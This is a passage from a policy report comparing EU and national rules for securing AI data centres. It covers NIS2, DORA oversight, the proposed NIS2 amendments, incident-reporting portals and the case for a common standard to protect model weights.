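| Background checks | Sensitive roles under NIS2 | Sensitive roles under NIS2; people who might reach the weights under the Code |
| Continuity and backups | NIS2, for the building's systems | NIS2, for the servers and the model |
| Proof of compliance | Dutch supervisor; possibly the BSI and the financial supervisors | Irish supervisor; AI Office |
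| Incident reports | Dutch response team; data protection authority | Irish response team; AI Office; data protection authority |

Suppose an intruder uses a stolen badge to enter a hall and copies the model's weights, some users' chats and the visitor log. The operator must send an early warning to the Dutch response team within 24 hours and normally has 72 hours to report the stolen log to the Dutch data protection authority. The developer has the same two deadlines in Ireland, and five days to report the theft to the AI Office. These five first reports go to five different authorities, none of them German, so the BSI would have to hear of the break-in from the police, the companies or its Dutch and Irish counterparts.

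Some of this repetition is useful. The operator knows who opened the door and the developer knows which files left the servers, so one report could not easily replace both. Two risk assessments of the same hall can also reveal a threat that one company missed. Separate registers and proofs of the same access controls are harder to justify, because they take up the companies' time without making the hall any safer.

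### Six methods of harmonisation

The EU instruments use six methods to bring national rules closer together.

| Method | Main example | What becomes uniform | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A directive's minimum | NIS2, CER Directive | Basic duties | Timing, additions and supervisors |
| A directly applicable implementing act | Implementing Regulation | Detailed technical text | How supervisors interpret "appropriate" |
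| A certificate | EUCS, once adopted | Test criteria | Who has to hold one |
| Mutual recognition | CADA's assurance levels | Effect of one authority's decision | The level each government requires |
| A funding condition | Gigafactory tender | Selection rules and model contract | Each winner's security plan |
| EU-level supervision | DORA | The overseer and its priorities | Which companies it reaches |

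Inspectors in different Member States can apply the same rule differently. For example, a Dutch inspector could accept a fence that an Irish inspector would reject. Certification reduces this difference by giving auditors the same test. Under mutual recognition, one authority decides and the others must accept its decision, so companies have a reason to look for the most lenient authority. CADA would let other governments object, which would protect against leniency but slow the decision.

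EU-level supervision deals with differences of judgement most directly, because one body interprets the rule for everyone. The AI Office already supervises the most capable models this way, but only has authority over their developers. For the companies that own and run data centres, the closest example of EU-level supervision is in finance.

### Supervision by the EU: DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation on technology risks in the financial sector, has applied since January 2025. Banks and insurers depend heavily on the same suppliers, so DORA places "critical" technology suppliers under the joint oversight of the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets.

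ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the authorities chose these providers. They collected the registers in which financial companies record their technology contracts. They then worked with national supervisors to assess how important each provider was to critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. Providers could respond before the final decision.

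ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), published on 18 November 2025, contains 19 companies. Two of them mainly run colocation data centres: Equinix (EMEA) B.V. and InterXion HeadQuarters B.V., part of the American group Digital Realty. It also includes companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, which run data centres for their own clouds. In *Inside the Ecosystem* (2026), Equinix attributes its designation to financial customers that rely on it for critical functions, and welcomes the oversight.

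One of the three authorities takes the lead for each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend improvements, including to physical security. The supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it will not. The lead authority can't fine a supplier for weak physical security, but it can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months, if the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, that is up to €100,000 a day.

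If a supplier ignores a serious risk, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of it. A colocation company would fear such an order far more than the penalty. But moving a bank's servers takes months and creates its own risks, so supervisors will hesitate to give the order.

DORA doesn't replace NIS2, so Equinix must still satisfy its NIS2 supervisor. DORA also does little to protect AI itself. A campus that only trains models would not appear in any bank's register, so the authorities would have no basis for designating it, however valuable its model weights. A campus could appear in a register if banks used models hosted there for important work, but supervisors would then be concerned more with the banks' operations and data than with what a thief could do with the model.

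The EU could adapt DORA's method to AI data centres. Under the Code of Practice, developers keep a register of every location that stores their model weights, much as banks record their suppliers under DORA. The AI Office could use those registers to find the buildings on which several leading models depend. Parliament and the Council would have to give it new powers to inspect the operators, and it would need staff who understand physical security and cooling as well as software.

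### The proposed limit on national additions

Member States can go beyond NIS2, and Belgium has done so by requiring companies to have a policy on how outsiders can report security flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes targeted amendments to NIS2 to simplify compliance*. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would amend NIS2 to end this freedom wherever the Commission has set the technical details by implementing act.

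A new paragraph in Article 21(5) would forbid Member States to impose "any further technical, methodological or sectoral requirements" on companies covered by an implementing act. One such act, the Implementing Regulation, already covers data centre and cloud providers, so the ban would probably affect them first. Belgium could keep its rule for hospitals but probably not for a colocation company. NIS2 would otherwise remain a minimum standard, and governments would still choose their supervisors and could set higher maximum fines.

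The proposed ban on stricter national requirements under NIS2 would turn the annex of the Implementing Regulation from a minimum into a fixed level. A Baltic government that wanted every large AI campus to hold fuel for 72 hours could not add that rule under NIS2, even if its intelligence service expected attacks on the grid. It could try to adopt the rule under the CER Directive, which allows stricter national requirements for digital infrastructure and which this proposal does not amend. Operators would argue that the government was avoiding the ban by renaming a NIS2 rule. The legislators could prevent that dispute by stating which physical requirements Member States may still set.

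The European Commission wants to create a category of "small mid-cap" companies, which would be supervised more lightly because they would count as important rather than essential entities. These companies have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Because meeting either financial limit is enough, an independent colocation company with 400 staff, a turnover of €120 million and €2 billion of buildings would change from an essential entity to an important one. This suits companies with few assets, but it would also end routine inspections of some very large buildings. An operator that its government had identified as critical would remain essential.

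Certification could also reduce repeated checks. A Member State could require a company to obtain the new "cyber posture" certificate. Supervisors could not order further security audits on the points it covers, but they could still carry out their own inspections. Each government could decide whether to require the certificate, so an operator might need it in one country but not in another.

ENISA would keep a register of all essential and important entities. The register would include company addresses and IP address ranges, but not the location or capacity of each data centre, so ENISA could not use it to count Europe's AI campuses. ENISA would also analyse the risks that companies working across borders create for other countries, and could recommend a joint examination team. For the Frankfurt campus, that team might include Dutch and German inspectors. ENISA could take part only if the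 national authorities asked.

The proposal is a directive, and governments would have 12 months to transpose it. Several missed the 21-month deadline for the original. The ban on additions might apply even in a Member State that transposes late, because once the deadline has passed, a company can often invoke a directive's clear prohibitions against the state. The new audit and certification rules would depend more on national legislation. In June 2026 Parliament was still preparing its first-reading position, according to BILL's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026).

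### One reporting portal or 27

Under the Commission's version of the Digital Omnibus, companies would send incident reports to one EU portal run by ENISA, which would forward each report to the right national body. The NIS2 deadlines and the events that trigger a report would stay the same, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The portal would also take reports under DORA, the CER Directive and the General Data Protection Regulation, among other laws listed in Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*.

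The AI Act is not on that list. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the European technology industry's association, asks the legislators to add it and to adopt one template for all reports. Without that addition, a developer would still have to report stolen weights separately to the AI Office.

In March, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal. Their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) argues that national response teams help victims as well as collecting their reports, and have spent years earning victims' trust. It also argues that most companies operate in only one or a few countries, and that a single store of incident reports from 27 states would attract attackers. The Commission had concluded in slides from a February meeting, included in the Council of the EU's *Digital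 Omnibus* (2026), that a portal could technically accommodate different national requirements, but this does not address the concern about trust.

The security objection has some force, because reports can describe weaknesses that a company has not yet fixed. It would be more convincing if national systems were all strong. France, the Netherlands and Spain praised their existing structures in the paper, and four months later the Commission took all three to court for not transposing NIS2. National portals would limit how much one intruder could steal, but having 27 of them would also give intruders more chances to find a weak one.

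The six largely got what they wanted. By June, more than a dozen states supported an ENISA information point instead, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. In its position of 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council replaced the EU portal with a national entry point in each Member State. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the EU-level information point remains, alongside provisions on cross-border reports. Talks with Parliament can start once Parliament has its own position, White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

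Data centre companies would lose less from this change than many others, because NIS2 already directs each of them to one country, however many campuses it has. In the Frankfurt example, a Dutch entry point could combine the operator's two reports, and an Irish one could combine two of the developer's three. An EU portal that left out the AI Act could not combine any more of them.

Common forms may help sooner. The NIS Cooperation Group adopted shared templates for NIS2 incident reports in May 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU adopts unified cyber incident reporting templates under NIS2* describes. If national authorities use them, the Dutch and Irish reports on the same break-in will at least contain comparable information, and the BSI could combine them more easily.

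### Should AI sites have one standard?

A binding EU standard for AI sites would matter most for protecting model weights. A developer may keep copies of the same weights in five countries. If four sites could resist a foreign intelligence service but the fifth could stop only a burglar, the protection at the other four would be largely wasted, because a thief needs only one copy. The country with the weak site would bear little of the harm, since a criminal group could use the stolen model anywhere. A common standard could specify the attackers that each kind of site must withstand, which neither NIS2 nor the AI Act does. It would also let an operator reuse one approved design across Europe.

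A common standard would require 27 governments to agree on the level of security. They have argued about EUCS since 2020, even though that scheme is voluntary. A compromise could be too weak for a site holding a leading model and too expensive for one that runs only freely downloadable models. The proposed ban on national additions would then prevent any government from correcting a weak standard on its own. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting several grades according to what a site holds and reviewing them every two years, but developers would have an incentive to understate the value of their models.

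The case for national discretion is strongest for physical threats. An AI campus near the Russian border does not face the same risk of sabotage as one in Portugal, and the governments concerned have information about those risks that they will not share with the Commission. They also control the police, the response to drones and much of the staff vetting. France's paired protection plans are a good example of what a state can do with such powers, and a uniform EU rule might never have produced them.

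But discretion protects a site only if the government uses it, and governments have a poor record on both directives. None of the three national systems compared above has a rule written for model weights. A government may also supervise a large employer leniently, knowing that much of the harm from a theft would fall abroad. The argument for national control is therefore much stronger for guards, police and power supply than for encryption or limits on outgoing data, which do not need to differ between countries.

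Industry standards could cover that second group without waiting for legislation. Engineers can revise them faster than Parliament and the Council can amend a law, and a developer could apply the same standard in Texas and Frankfurt. Auditors already know ISO/IEC 27001 and EN 50600. Bitkom wants the NIS2 amendments to put EU-wide standardisation first and to prevent national additions, and DIGITALEUROPE wants reporting templates to follow international standards. A company with sites in six countries would save significant money if all six accepted the same audit.

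Companies would have a large say in writing such standards, however, and a reason to keep them low, since they would pay for any extra protection. EU product law offers a partial solution, in which legislators set the required result and standards bodies work out how to test for it. For AI sites, the Commission could specify the kind of attacker a site must withstand and let engineers choose the locks, sensors and test methods. Covering in-house training sites that fall outside NIS2 would still require new legislation.
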